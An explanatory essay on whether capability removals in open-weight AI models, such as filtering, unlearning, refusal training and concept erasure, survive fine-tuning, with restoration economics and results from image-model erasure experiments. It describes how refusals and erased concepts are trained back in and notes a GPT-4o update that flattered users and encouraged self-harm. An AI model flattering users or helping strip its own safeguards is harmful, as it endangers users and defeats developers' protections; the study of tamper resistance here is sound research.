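# Whether capability removals survive once open-weight users have reasons to undo them

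## What it means to remove a capability from a model people can download

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Before releasing one, its developer sometimes performs a capability removal, a step meant to leave the model unable to do a particular thing, such as draw nude bodies, imitate a living painter or answer questions about dangerous biology. Developers do this before release because they lose control of the model afterwards. Anyone who downloads it can then train the missing ability back in. How long a removal lasts therefore depends on how hard it is to reverse and how many people want to try.

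### What people download

A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers. The model turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding with these numbers, and training adjusts them until the outputs come out right. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the large language model gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion weights in a file of 60.8 GiB. That file fits on an ordinary memory stick. The model's capabilities are spread across the weights, with no part labeled "virology", and nobody yet knows how to cleanly delete one subject from the file.

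A developer cannot recall the copies of a model that people have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, which ran only on the company's servers, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b this way, because people were downloading it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a model hub where people publish and download models and adapters. A hub can delete its own copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), that is a real barrier to many casual malicious users, but a motivated person can still find a copy on another site or get one from someone who saved it.

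Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The user supplies examples of the output they want. At each step, a program measures how far the model's output is from a batch of those examples, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The original training works on the same principle, but fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the computation because it starts from the finished model. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, which anyone fine-tuning it does not have to repeat.

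An adapter stores changes to a model in a small separate file and leaves the downloaded weights as they are. The most common kind is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a table of weights *W*, fine-tuning produces two thin tables, *B* and *A*, and the model then uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. A square table 2,880 numbers wide (the internal width of gpt-oss) holds about 8.3 million weights, while *B* and *A* together hold about 92,000 if their shared inner dimension is 16. People publish adapters separately from the model, and a user loads one alongside the original weights.

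A merge is a new model made by combining the weights of two or more existing models, in the simplest case by averaging the weights at each position. Merging requires no training. It generally works only when the existing models were all derived from the same original model, because otherwise the weights at matching positions have unrelated functions. An ability that someone trained into one of these models can appear in the merged model, though perhaps in a weaker form.

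Compressed copies are made by quantization, which rounds each weight so that it takes up fewer bits. At 16 bits per weight, a common precision, gpt-oss-120b would fill about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI rounded most of its weights to 4.25 bits so that the model fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor. Hobbyists compress other models the same way to run them at home. Casper and colleagues list merging and quantization among the changes that can impair a model's safety, though most research on safeguards has tested only fine-tuning.

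### What developers do before release

Developers rely on four main measures. Filtering the training data removes a capability if the filter catches enough. Refusal training and separate filters shipped with the model only hide it. Unlearning, called concept erasure in image models, is meant to remove a capability, but current evidence suggests that it mostly hides it.

Data filtering means leaving material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter to keep language models from learning biology relevant to weapons. A program first checked every document for suspect terms and kept those with fewer than two, which made up more than 90% of the total. In the two-stage version, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents then read the rest and removed those it scored as risky. Filtering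 used less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the team saw no loss on unrelated tasks. The resulting models lack the knowledge, though enough further training can still supply it.

How well filtering works depends heavily on the quality of the filter. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and removed about half of several biology datasets, which still left a lot of biology in them. Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss as a case where filtering proved ineffective, and they complain that developers seldom publish how much data they removed, which makes such failures hard to explain.

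Unlearning takes a finished model and trains it further so that it loses chosen knowledge. In one method, circuit breaking, the developer fine-tunes the model so that dangerous text produces internal activity unrelated to what it produced before, while ordinary text produces the same activity as before. Concept erasure edits a trained image model so that it no longer draws a chosen person, style, object or type of content. Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image models, did something similar to its FLUX.2 family. Its paper *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress sexual images of real people and of children cut successful attacks by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions. The evaluation used nearly 4,000 attack prompts but did not measure what happens when a user fine-tunes the model or loads an adapter. The company expects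 this to be harder than with rival models but has not yet shown that it is.

There are good reasons to doubt that unlearning removes knowledge from a model. A language model's layers build up an internal representation, which an output stage turns into words. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues mathematically that the output stage can become almost insensitive to a fact while the layers below still encode it. The argument would not apply to a method that rewrote those layers thoroughly enough, but *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found the predicted residue in practice. Adding a correction to the activity of an unlearned model's middle and later layers restored more than half of the lost performance in English, although none of the forgotten material was used to compute the correction. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes suppressed behaviour, weakened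 knowledge and true forgetting, and classes most of the common training-based methods as suppression. Another survey, *SoK* (2025), describes suppression as a pragmatic goal that some methods choose because full erasure is hard to guarantee and may damage the rest of the model.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests it could still fulfil, so it does not remove the capability. A user who is told "I can't help with that" cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the capability or was trained to refuse. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse a wide range of requests but warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the refusals away.

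A separate filter is a second program that inspects the user's request, or the model's output, and blocks what it flags. This can work well on a company's own servers, but users who run the model on their own computers can choose not to run the filter. Black Forest Labs supplies filters with its open models, and the licences for its most capable ones require users to keep the filters on, but this only stops users who obey the licence. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, still see some value in such filters because they prevent accidents and deter people with little skill.

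### Three questions that people run together

The technical question of whether somebody can undo a removal is close to settled. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, and that a developer can only hope to make the job laborious.

Bengio and colleagues expect that many users of open-weight models will have neither the skill nor the incentive to undo a removal. But users can also undo one unintentionally. Fine-tuning on unrelated material can bring back an erased concept, which researchers call concept resurgence, so a user who only wanted a model to generate better landscapes may restore something the developer took out. Deliberate fine-tuning on material about the removed subject is called relearning.

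Tse and colleagues sort users by what they can do: ordinary users who never touch the weights, skilled developers with a single machine and public fine-tuning tools, professional teams, and actors with resources close to those of the original developer. Ordinary users regain a removed capability only if someone in a more capable group restores it and publishes the result.

Whether a capability can be restored and whether ordinary users ever get it back are separate questions, and the answers can differ for the same model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned copies of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see how far an attacker could get. The company kept those copies to itself, so no ordinary user ever ran one. A laboratory paper that reports a successful restoration likewise shows only that restoration is technically possible.

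### Recovery cost

If almost any removal can fail, it is useful to measure how much it takes to undo one. Recovery cost is the smallest amount of data, computing or money needed to make the altered model match a reference model on a target, which is a score chosen to compare the two. The reference model is identical except that its developer skipped the removal. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a removal holds when someone deliberately changes the weights, so a higher recovery cost means greater tamper resistance.

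This definition is hard to apply for two reasons. Researchers can test only the methods they think of, so a successful attack gives an upper limit on the minimum effort needed to restore the capability, and a cleverer attacker may need less. The reference model is also usually unavailable, because developers rarely publish the version without the removal. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own matching model on unfiltered data for comparison.

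The choice of target matters more than it may seem, and results on the same model can differ because of it.

- **Text loss** is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word (strictly, each word fragment) that actually came next in a text on the removed subject. Matching the reference here is a strict demand, because every fact and turn of phrase in the text counts.
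- **A benchmark** is a fixed set of questions. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a four-option multiple-choice test of biology with some bearing on weapons. Guessing scores 25 percent, and they trained their unfiltered model only until it reached about 50, so the whole distance between ignorance and full recovery is some 25 points. Models can also pick up points from the way the options read, and the team prepared a version of the test to limit such shortcuts.
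- **Practical use** asks whether the model now does the job its user had in mind. That can be far easier than matching a twin. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt, so a user with the right textbook may need no training at all, while the same model without the textbook still fails the benchmark.

Researchers also measure attacks in different units. Casper and colleagues note that these include tokens (word fragments), training steps, computing and effort. They point out that an attack lasting thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A tenfold increase could still leave that cost trivial. They consider it unclear whether having to collect suitable training data would slow an attacker more than the training itself.

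Users who want a removed capability can restore it in the same model, by whatever means, or substitute another model that never lost it. Somebody who wants nude figures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image model whose developer filtered such pictures out of the training data, can train them back in or simply load version 1.5. A sensible person won't put more effort into restoration than a good substitute would take. In most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one existing open model performed nearly as well without modification as the copy of gpt-oss-120b that the company had fine-tuned for harm. The absence of restored copies is therefore weak evidence that a removal was hard to undo, because users may have had no reason to try.

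### Why users undo removals

Sexual content is probably the most common reason people undo a removal. Many adults want legal erotica, but the same restored ability also serves criminals. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. People also want likenesses of real people, for satire, fan art and portraits of themselves, but also for fake nudes of people who never agreed to them. Others want the style of a particular artist, which a developer may have erased to avoid a dispute. Political censorship gives users a motive they can state openly, since they may object to a model that evades questions about, say, the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. These users probably need to undo refusal training more often than they need to restore missing knowledge.

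Some people undo safeguards to study them, as OpenAI did with its own model. Others want better general quality and may not care about the forbidden subject. Unlearning can give them a reason to undo it, since the methods that best withstand fine-tuning tend to reduce a model's general knowledge and fluency, according to Casper and colleagues. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, in which the AI company Thinking Machines explains how it plans to release models, treats whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general ones as an unresolved research question. Still others intend harm, such as building a weapon or attacking a computer network.

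The number of people who want a removed capability back varies greatly by capability. Many people want models that produce erotica, depict famous faces or refuse fewer requests, and many of them see nothing wrong with this and will discuss it openly, share their work and improve on each other's. Very few people want to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, and those who aren't researchers have strong reasons to keep quiet about it. A removal that is easy to undo may therefore last for years if few people want the capability back, while one that is much harder to undo may fail quickly if many do.

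## Why a single successful restoration can serve every user

Files are easy to copy, so once one person has restored a capability and published the result, everyone else can download it. This argument is older than open-weight models. Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft made a well-known version of it in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), mostly about music and films. Sellers were then investing in digital rights management (DRM), software that encrypts a song or film and lets customers use it only on the seller's terms. The researchers asked what DRM could achieve while people had other ways to share files, such as file-sharing programs, copied discs and passwords sent by email. They collectively called these channels the darknet.

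### A few copiers are enough

The argument assumes that some users of any mass-market work will get it in a form they can copy, that people will copy works that interest them if they can, and that fast connections link these people. If the first assumption holds, every protection system leaks, because somebody, perhaps an expert, will break it, or a copy will get out before the seller applies the protection. Everyone else can then copy the leaked version. *DarkNet* (2002), a post on a Princeton University blog, called this "break once, infringe anywhere" and said independent security experts had agreed on it for years.

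The argument fits open-weight models better than it fitted films in one respect. DRM designers tried to build systems in which breaking one customer's player wouldn't help anyone break another's, and they could send out an update after a break. A model developer can't update downloaded copies, and because those copies are identical, an adapter that restores a removed capability in one restores it in all of them.

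Reducing the number of people who can break a protection may only briefly delay the spread of copies. The blog post *peer to peer and exponential math* (2006) made this point in reply to a critic who complained that the darknet paper "proves too much" and wanted the law to shrink the black market, as it tries to do with drugs. Nobody can duplicate a kilo of cocaine, so stopping 90 percent of it at the border cuts consumption by about 90 percent. Suppose instead that 1,000 people upload an album and the number of copies doubles every six hours. If DRM and a ban on cracking tools cut the number of uploaders to five, the album needs log₂(200), or about 7.6, extra doublings to reach a million people, a delay of about 46 hours.

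The six-hour doubling time is a guess, and the length of the delay depends on it. If an altered model interests few people, its audience might take a month to double, and the same cut in uploaders would then delay its spread by nearly eight months. Going from one uploader to none would prevent the spread, because there would be no copy to share.

Biddle and colleagues argued that the effectiveness of DRM depends on how files spread. Even sophisticated DRM would be useless if files could reach all interested users instantly, they wrote, while even weak DRM would work very well if people shared only within small isolated groups. They thought the interesting cases lay between these extremes and called for measurements of how fast files spread. They also set aside military, industrial and personal secrets, which few people hold. A language model with its virology knowledge removed is hard to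 place in their theory, because a great many people have the file but hardly any of them want the missing knowledge.

### Only the best effort counts

Economists would call a published restoration a public good because everyone can use it once it exists, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the supply of a public good can be the sum, the minimum or the maximum of individual efforts. If each person forges one link of a chain, for example, the supply is the minimum, because the chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Hirshleifer called the rule for the maximum "best-shot". Restoration roughly follows this rule, because users take the best restored version and ignore the others.

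In Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, person *i* gains *v*ᵢ if the effort succeeds and gives up *c*ᵢ for each unit of effort. When only the best effort counts, the person with the highest ratio *v*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ does all the work and the rest free ride. The average user's skill therefore hardly matters. A developer who makes restoration too hard for 99 percent of users has gained little if the most motivated expert is in the other 1 percent.

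Free riding could also protect a removal if everybody waits for somebody else to undo it. Hirshleifer found that people undersupply best-shot goods more than ordinary ones, and *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports laboratory experiments in which behaviour strongly matched the theory. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled the problem as a game called the volunteer's dilemma. Each of *n* people gains *b* if anyone acts, and whoever acts loses *c*, which is less than *b*. When everyone follows the same strategy, each person must be indifferent between acting and waiting, so the chance that none of the others acts must equal *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody acts is then (*c*/*b*) raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). If *c* is half of *b*, a pair fails to act 25 percent of the time and a very large group almost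 50 percent of the time, so on this account a removal would be safer with more users.

Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, looked for people who volunteer rather than wait for someone else to do it. They put subjects in groups of two to eight and gave everyone but one unlucky member $10. Any of the others could give up $1 or $4 so that the unlucky member received the rest of a $10 payment, and only the first volunteer paid. Someone who only wanted the unlucky member to get the money would wait until the last of the 30 seconds allowed. But between 15 and 36 percent of subjects, depending on the version of the experiment, volunteered at the first possible instant, which suggests that they wanted to do it themselves. If 15 percent of a population is like this, a random group of 50 has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing no such person.

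That is probably enough to support the claim that numbers matter, though giving up $4 is a much smaller sacrifice than spending weeks on a model. Raising the price from $1 to $4 cut the share of eager volunteers from 22 to 15 percent when they stayed anonymous, and from 36 to 19 percent when the experimenters announced who had paid. Recognition therefore helped most when the price was low. Someone who restores nudity to an image model can be thanked publicly, but nobody restoring knowledge of pathogens would want that. Volunteers also leave some useful programs unwritten. Johnson (2002), in *Open Source Software*, modelled programmers deciding whether to write something that everyone may then use, partly to explain these gaps.

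Users may also disagree about whether a restoration does any good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider well-meaning people who each judge independently whether to take a step that any one of them could take alone. Only one of them has to favour the step for it to happen. In one of their calculations, each person has about a 16 percent chance of mistaking a harmful step for a beneficial one, so among four people the chance that somebody takes it is about one half. Their historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, as many others could have done.

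### How long before somebody succeeds

The same calculation gives a simple model of how long a removal lasts. Let *N* be the number of people who might restore the capability, and let *p* be the chance that any one of them does so and publishes the result in a given period, say a month. One person fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *N* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the removal survives *t* periods with probability

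*S*(*t*) = (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*).

With *N* = 10,000 people and *p* = 0.0001, each person is very unlikely to succeed, but the removal has only about a 37 percent chance of surviving one period and a 14 percent chance of surviving two. This *p* is illustrative, and the table keeps it fixed while varying *N*.

| People who might restore it | Chance of surviving 1 period | Chance of surviving 12 periods |
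|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.0006% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | practically none |

If each of *N* people has a small chance *p* of restoring the capability, the chance that at least one succeeds depends almost entirely on *Np*. Making restoration ten times less likely for each person therefore helps the developer about as much as having a tenth as many people try.

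*N* is hard to count because users differ. It is far smaller than the number of people who download a model, many of whom will never try to restore anything. A single expert with an even chance of success in each period endangers a removal as much as 6,900 people who each have *p* = 0.0001. This is Varian's result again, so a developer who knows how many people use a model still knows rather little about how long the removal will hold.

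### Who restores a capability and who downloads it

A person will try to restore a capability if the benefit to them, including any enjoyment or credit, outweighs the money and effort required. If no single person gains enough, a pooled reward can make up the difference. For example, 2,000 people who would each pay $5 can together offer $10,000, even if none of them would spend $100 alone.

Collecting money for a restoration is difficult because each user would prefer the others to pay. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, proposed that an entrepreneur take pledges, collect the money only if enough people sign up, and otherwise pay the signatories for having pledged. In his basic model, pledging is then each person's best choice whatever the others do. Such a scheme needs publicity, so it suits popular and legal capabilities much better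 than dangerous ones.

The restorer must also publish, which a company that fine-tunes a model for its own use may see no reason to do.

Every other user then faces a smaller decision. User *j* adopts the restored model if

*v*ⱼ − *s*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ > *u*ⱼ,

where *v*ⱼ is the value of having the capability back, *s*ⱼ the cost of finding a copy (legal risk included), *q*ⱼ the loss if restoration has made the model worse in other ways, and *u*ⱼ the net value of the best substitute.

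The simplest form of the darknet argument treats *s*ⱼ as zero, but Biddle and colleagues gave several examples of legal action increasing it. Napster, which made file sharing popular in 1999, ran a searchable index of songs that users kept on their own computers. A court made the company block certain searches and then police its whole network, and users left as the library shrank. Gnutella, a later network, had no central index, but a tiny fraction of its users supplied most of the files, and anyone could trace those users.

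The four researchers expected that if legal pressure closed the big networks, people would go on sharing among friends, and that this would work extremely well for the most popular titles. It would presumably work less well for rarer files. A model hub has a public index, as Napster did, so takedowns should make altered models harder to find, at least until people repackage them under other names.

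### Four predictions

A removal should fail sooner when more people are motivated to undo it. If a removal lasted for years even though skilled people badly wanted the capability, had no good substitute, and needed no scarce ingredient to restore it, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Long survival is harder to interpret when demand is low and anyone who restores the capability has reason to keep it secret, as with dangerous biology, because the removal could have failed without anyone else hearing of it.

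Removals should last longer when every attempt needs the same scarce resource. The survival formula assumes independent attempts, but they are not independent if all 10,000 people need one dataset that few laboratories hold. Suppose the dataset has a 20 percent chance of being obtainable. The removal then survives with probability 0.8 + 0.2(1 − *p*)^(*Nt*), which never drops below 80 percent however many people try. Fine-tuning experiments can measure how much data a restoration takes, but not how hard the data is to get.

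A removal that depends on a shared bottleneck might hold for a long time and then fail suddenly, because the bottleneck can disappear for everyone at once. Skill is such a bottleneck until somebody publishes a method. Code that unlocked DVDs spread across websites and even T-shirts, although American law in principle made developing it a crime. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes early-stage work on deliberately creating a bottleneck by encrypting a model's parameters so that only authorised users with a key can modify them. Biddle and colleagues thought it naive to expect secret keys in consumer devices to stay secret for long. A key with only a few holders might stay secret longer, but a single leak would still remove the bottleneck for everyone.

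A removal should matter less when good substitutes exist. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a test of practical biology troubleshooting. If OpenAI had fully removed this ability from gpt-oss-120b, anyone who wanted it could have downloaded one of the other two, so the removal might have protected almost nobody even if it had lasted indefinitely.

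A restored model also soon has newer substitutes. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the closed frontier. If the newer models also lack the removed capability, some users will keep the restored one for that purpose. Lawful substitutes also reduce demand. In 2002, when renting a film cost a few dollars, only someone very determined or very short of money would download one illegally, and Biddle and colleagues advised sellers to compete on convenience and price instead of adding more security.

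A removal can be worth having even if it is temporary. Game publishers who buy Denuvo, a copy-protection system, are paying mainly to protect early sales. For dangerous capabilities, the benefit is time to prepare. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the gap between the most advanced models and those anyone can run an "adaptation buffer", and notes that it often takes only a couple of years for something that needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* also treats raising acquisition costs as a way to gain limited time. It recommends using that time to put safeguards around the other things a person needs to cause harm with an AI capability, because those may stay scarce after the models are widely available. For a biological weapon, they might include laboratory materials.

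On this view, a removal only has to last until an equally capable substitute appears, because after that it protects very little. If the substitute takes a year to appear, a removal that fails after eleven months has done most of what it could. The value of those months depends on whether anybody uses them to prepare, and it is harder to see what preparation would help the people whose faces end up in fake nudes.

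## Image models: erased concepts after further training

In the survival formula, *N* includes only people who try to restore a capability. If concept resurgence, the accidental return of an erased concept, is common in image models, *N* should also include many people who never wanted the concept back. Some experiments have tested accidental return by training on images that don't show the erased concept, and others have tested deliberate relearning. Most of these experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight model from 2022, because researchers can erase concepts from it and retrain it many times with little compute.

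### Two ways to erase a concept

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At step *t*, the network predicts the noise in the noisy picture *x*ₜ, either with the prompt *c*, written ε(*x*ₜ, *c*, *t*), or without it, written ε(*x*ₜ, *t*). The difference between the two predictions gives the direction in which the prompt shifts the picture, and image programs normally amplify this difference so that the result follows the prompt closely.

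ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) trains the model to move the other way. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, keep a frozen copy of the original model, with weights θ\*, and fine-tune a second copy, θ, towards this target:

ε_θ(*x*ₜ, *c*, *t*) ← ε_θ\*(*x*ₜ, *t*) − η[ε_θ\*(*x*ₜ, *c*, *t*) − ε_θ\*(*x*ₜ, *t*)].

If *c* is "Van Gogh", the bracketed term points towards Van Gogh, the minus sign reverses that direction, and η sets the strength of the push away. The copy being trained produces half-finished pictures from the words "Van Gogh". The frozen copy predicts the noise in each picture, once with those words and once without, and the training program combines the two predictions into the target. The developer supplies only the name and no pictures, and training takes 1,000 steps.

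ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, and suits erasing a named artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers, which weakens the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so it suits erasing nudity. The ESD paper contrasted the method with filters that users can switch off, and claimed that nobody could circumvent it "even if a user has access to model weights".

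UCE (Unified Concept Editing) involves no training. In a cross-attention layer, a table of weights *W* converts the vector *c* that represents a word into *Wc*, which the rest of the network uses to draw. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change the table so that the name of the painter Kelly McKernan, for example, produces what the word "art" used to produce. Given a list *E* of words to erase and a list *P* of words to preserve, UCE chooses the *W* that minimises

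Σ_{*i*∈*E*} ‖*Wc*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ\*‖² + Σ_{*j*∈*P*} ‖*Wc*ⱼ − *W*_old *c*ⱼ‖²,

where *v*ᵢ\* is the old table's output for the replacement word. This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting its derivative to zero gives

*W* = (Σ_*E* *v*ᵢ\**c*ᵢᵀ + Σ_*P* *W*_old *c*ⱼ*c*ⱼᵀ)(Σ_*E* *c*ᵢ*c*ᵢᵀ + Σ_*P* *c*ⱼ*c*ⱼᵀ)⁻¹,

which a computer can evaluate in less than a minute. For nudity, the replacement is an empty prompt. UCE could erase 100 artists at once with little damage, but at 500 a score for how well pictures matched their captions fell from 31.3 to 21.1.

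UCE edits only cross-attention, so whatever the other layers encode about the look of a McKernan painting stays in the model. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, sort most erasure methods into those that change the model's predictions, such as ESD, and those that change its cross-attention, such as UCE. They criticise both for reducing a concept to a keyword or two. A user can, for example, ask for the first Black US president without typing "Barack Obama".

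### What returns by accident

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) ran the main test of whether erased concepts return by accident. They applied seven erasure methods to four tasks: forgetting 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (automobiles, ships and birds), or unsafe content (hate, harassment, violence and self-harm). They then fine-tuned each model on data that excluded what they had erased. For the celebrity task, they used 250 images of ten other celebrities. They trained for 1,000 steps, usually with a LoRA adapter, but fine-tuned all the weights for the erasure method UCE.

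Five of the methods appear below. EraseDiff retrains the model much as ESD does, SalUn retrains only the weights that matter most to the concept, and MACE combines a direct edit with fine-tuning. The scores, taken before and after the extra training, are the share of test images in which a classifier detected the erased content, so a successful erasure scores near zero.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three objects | Unsafe content |
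|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.547 → 0.840 |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.000 → 0.367 | 0.002 → 0.995 | 0.317 → 0.876 |
| SalUn | 0.363 → 0.939 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.831 → 0.913 | 0.840 → 0.872 |
| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.100 → 0.267 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.275 → 0.319 |
| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.649 → 0.670 |

Further training reversed nearly all of the erasure that ESD and EraseDiff had achieved on objects, and nearly all of ESD's erasure of celebrities. Iron Man came back much less, but that test used only five prompts, so its scores are rough. UCE's results hardly changed on any task.

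However, UCE's stability on unsafe content means little, because UCE had barely reduced such content to begin with, so there was almost nothing for fine-tuning to restore. The team chose prompts that had at least a 70 percent chance of producing an inappropriate image, and UCE still scored 0.649 before fine-tuning. SalUn's stability on objects means little for the same reason.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave similar results in a smaller test of three methods on three tasks. With ESD, the score rose from 0.291 to 0.929 on celebrities and from 0.155 to 0.780 on unsafe content, but Iron Man did not return at all. With UCE, the score on celebrities stayed below 0.005.

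Much less training can bring erased concepts back. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, some resurgence appeared within 20 training steps. The team also saw erased objects appear unprompted, such as an automobile in response to a request for an airplane, but in fewer than 1 percent of test prompts.

The "unrelated" training images were still similar in kind to the erased concepts. Pictures of George Takei, like pictures of Jennifer Aniston, are portraits of a celebrity, and the object task also used pictures of other objects. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training on landscapes would bring back a celebrity, but it does cover plenty of ordinary use, since somebody who wants better portraits will train on portraits. If that person publishes the resulting adapter, anyone who loads it into the same erased model also regains the ability to generate the erased celebrities, possibly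 without either person knowing.

### Why fine-tuning reverses an erasure

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain resurgence geometrically. Suppose that erasing a celebrity moves the model's weights ten units north. Training on other celebrities might then move the weights mostly east but slightly south, and after enough steps the southward movement would cancel the erasure. A user can therefore undo an erasure without trying to, if the training moves the weights back along the directions in which the erasure moved them.

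They prove a version of this for a simplified model in which the network is a single table of weights. Let *C* be the set of erased directions and *S* the set of directions in which fine-tuning pushes, and let *P*_C and *P*_S be the operations that keep only the part of a vector lying in each. If the erasure was perfect, the part of the fine-tuning gradient that falls in *C* satisfies

‖*P*_C ∇*L*ₜ‖ ≥ 2√(1 − αₜ) · √γ, where γ = λ_min(*P*_S *P*_C *P*_S).

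Here 1 − αₜ is the proportion of noise in the picture at step *t*, and γ measures the overlap between *S* and *C*. A second bound shows that the weights move further along erased directions in which the training images vary little, because the images constrain the weights little in those directions.

This bound doesn't prove the paper's conclusion that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable. λ_min is the overlap of the fine-tuning direction that overlaps least, and if *S* has more dimensions than *C*, at least one direction in *S* must have no overlap with *C*. Then γ is zero and the bound doesn't guarantee any resurgence, even if other directions overlap heavily. The geometric picture may still be right, and the measured scores fit it. The paper acknowledges that the analysis may not extend to real, nonlinear networks.

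The team conjectures that UCE is stable because it attaches a name directly to something more general, such as "a person", in the cross-attention layers, which link words to pictures. This would suit a celebrity, whose name is nearly the only way to ask for them, better than violence, which a prompt can evoke in countless ways. The celebrities stayed erased even when the team retrained only those layers.

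In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George and colleagues (2025) tested how closely related to an erased concept the training images must be to bring it back. According to *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026), George and colleagues fine-tuned erased models in stages, from subjects close in meaning to the erased one to more distant ones, and recorded the first stage at which the erased subject reappeared. Erased content came back under every erasure method they examined.

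Aladawi and colleagues used the same design with ten stages and up to 500 images, and got more mixed results. They counted a concept as revived once a classifier recognised it in at least 30 percent of images and the images scored close to the original model's on how well they matched the prompt. Golf balls erased with ESD-u returned after only 50 images, and Van Gogh's style returned at the sixth stage. The style never returned under ESD-x or UCE. Neither concept returned under Receler, a method that inserts small erasing modules and trains them against hostile prompts. Across the eight combinations of method and concept, the concept revived in three and stayed erased in four. In the remaining one, UCE on golf balls, the method had erased little in the first place.

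Staged training makes late revivals hard to interpret. By the sixth stage, the model has trained on all the subjects closer to Van Gogh, so his style's return might be due to the latest images or to the accumulated effect of all the training before them. Training a fresh copy of the erased model on each group separately would distinguish between these explanations. The design also falls somewhere between accidental and deliberate revival, since few ordinary users would order their training images by closeness to a concept they didn't know was missing.

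### Restoring a concept on purpose

UCE does much worse when somebody tries to undo it. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) used ESD and UCE to erase ten kinds of object and five painting styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to restore them in two ways. The first was a standard personalisation technique, which fine-tunes a model on a few pictures of a subject. The second reversed ESD's training objective to pull the model towards the erased concept.

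On average, a classifier recognised the ten objects in 74.9 percent of the original model's pictures. ESD cut this to 0.5 percent, but reversed training brought it back to 76.7 percent, slightly above the original, and personalisation brought it to 47.0 percent. UCE cut recognition to 11.2 percent, and reversed training restored it to 48.8 percent and personalisation to 58.3 percent. UCE therefore lost most of its effect here, though it had barely changed in the accidental tests. Results varied widely between objects. When reversed training was applied after UCE, French horns returned almost completely, while tench, a kind of fish, reached only 4.5 percent, compared with 68 percent in the original model.

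Both recovery techniques took less than seven minutes on one high-end gaming graphics card. Liu and Zhang timed them on cassette players, which the original model drew recognisably only 6.8 percent of the time, so the figure measures how long the procedure runs rather than how long a good result takes. Even ten such runs would take less than 70 minutes on the same card.

Their results don't quite support their conclusion that the concepts had been dormant in the model all along. Personalisation is designed to teach a model subjects it has never seen, such as a customer's dog, so it might have taught the erased model about churches from scratch. After personalisation, some of the styles scored far above the original model, which suggests that much of the gain came from the new pictures. For reversed training, the paper leaves it unclear whether the training target came from the erased model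 or the original one. Anyone who had the original would not need to repair the erased version. A comparison with a model that had never seen the objects would help to show whether the erased model recovered the concepts or learned them anew.

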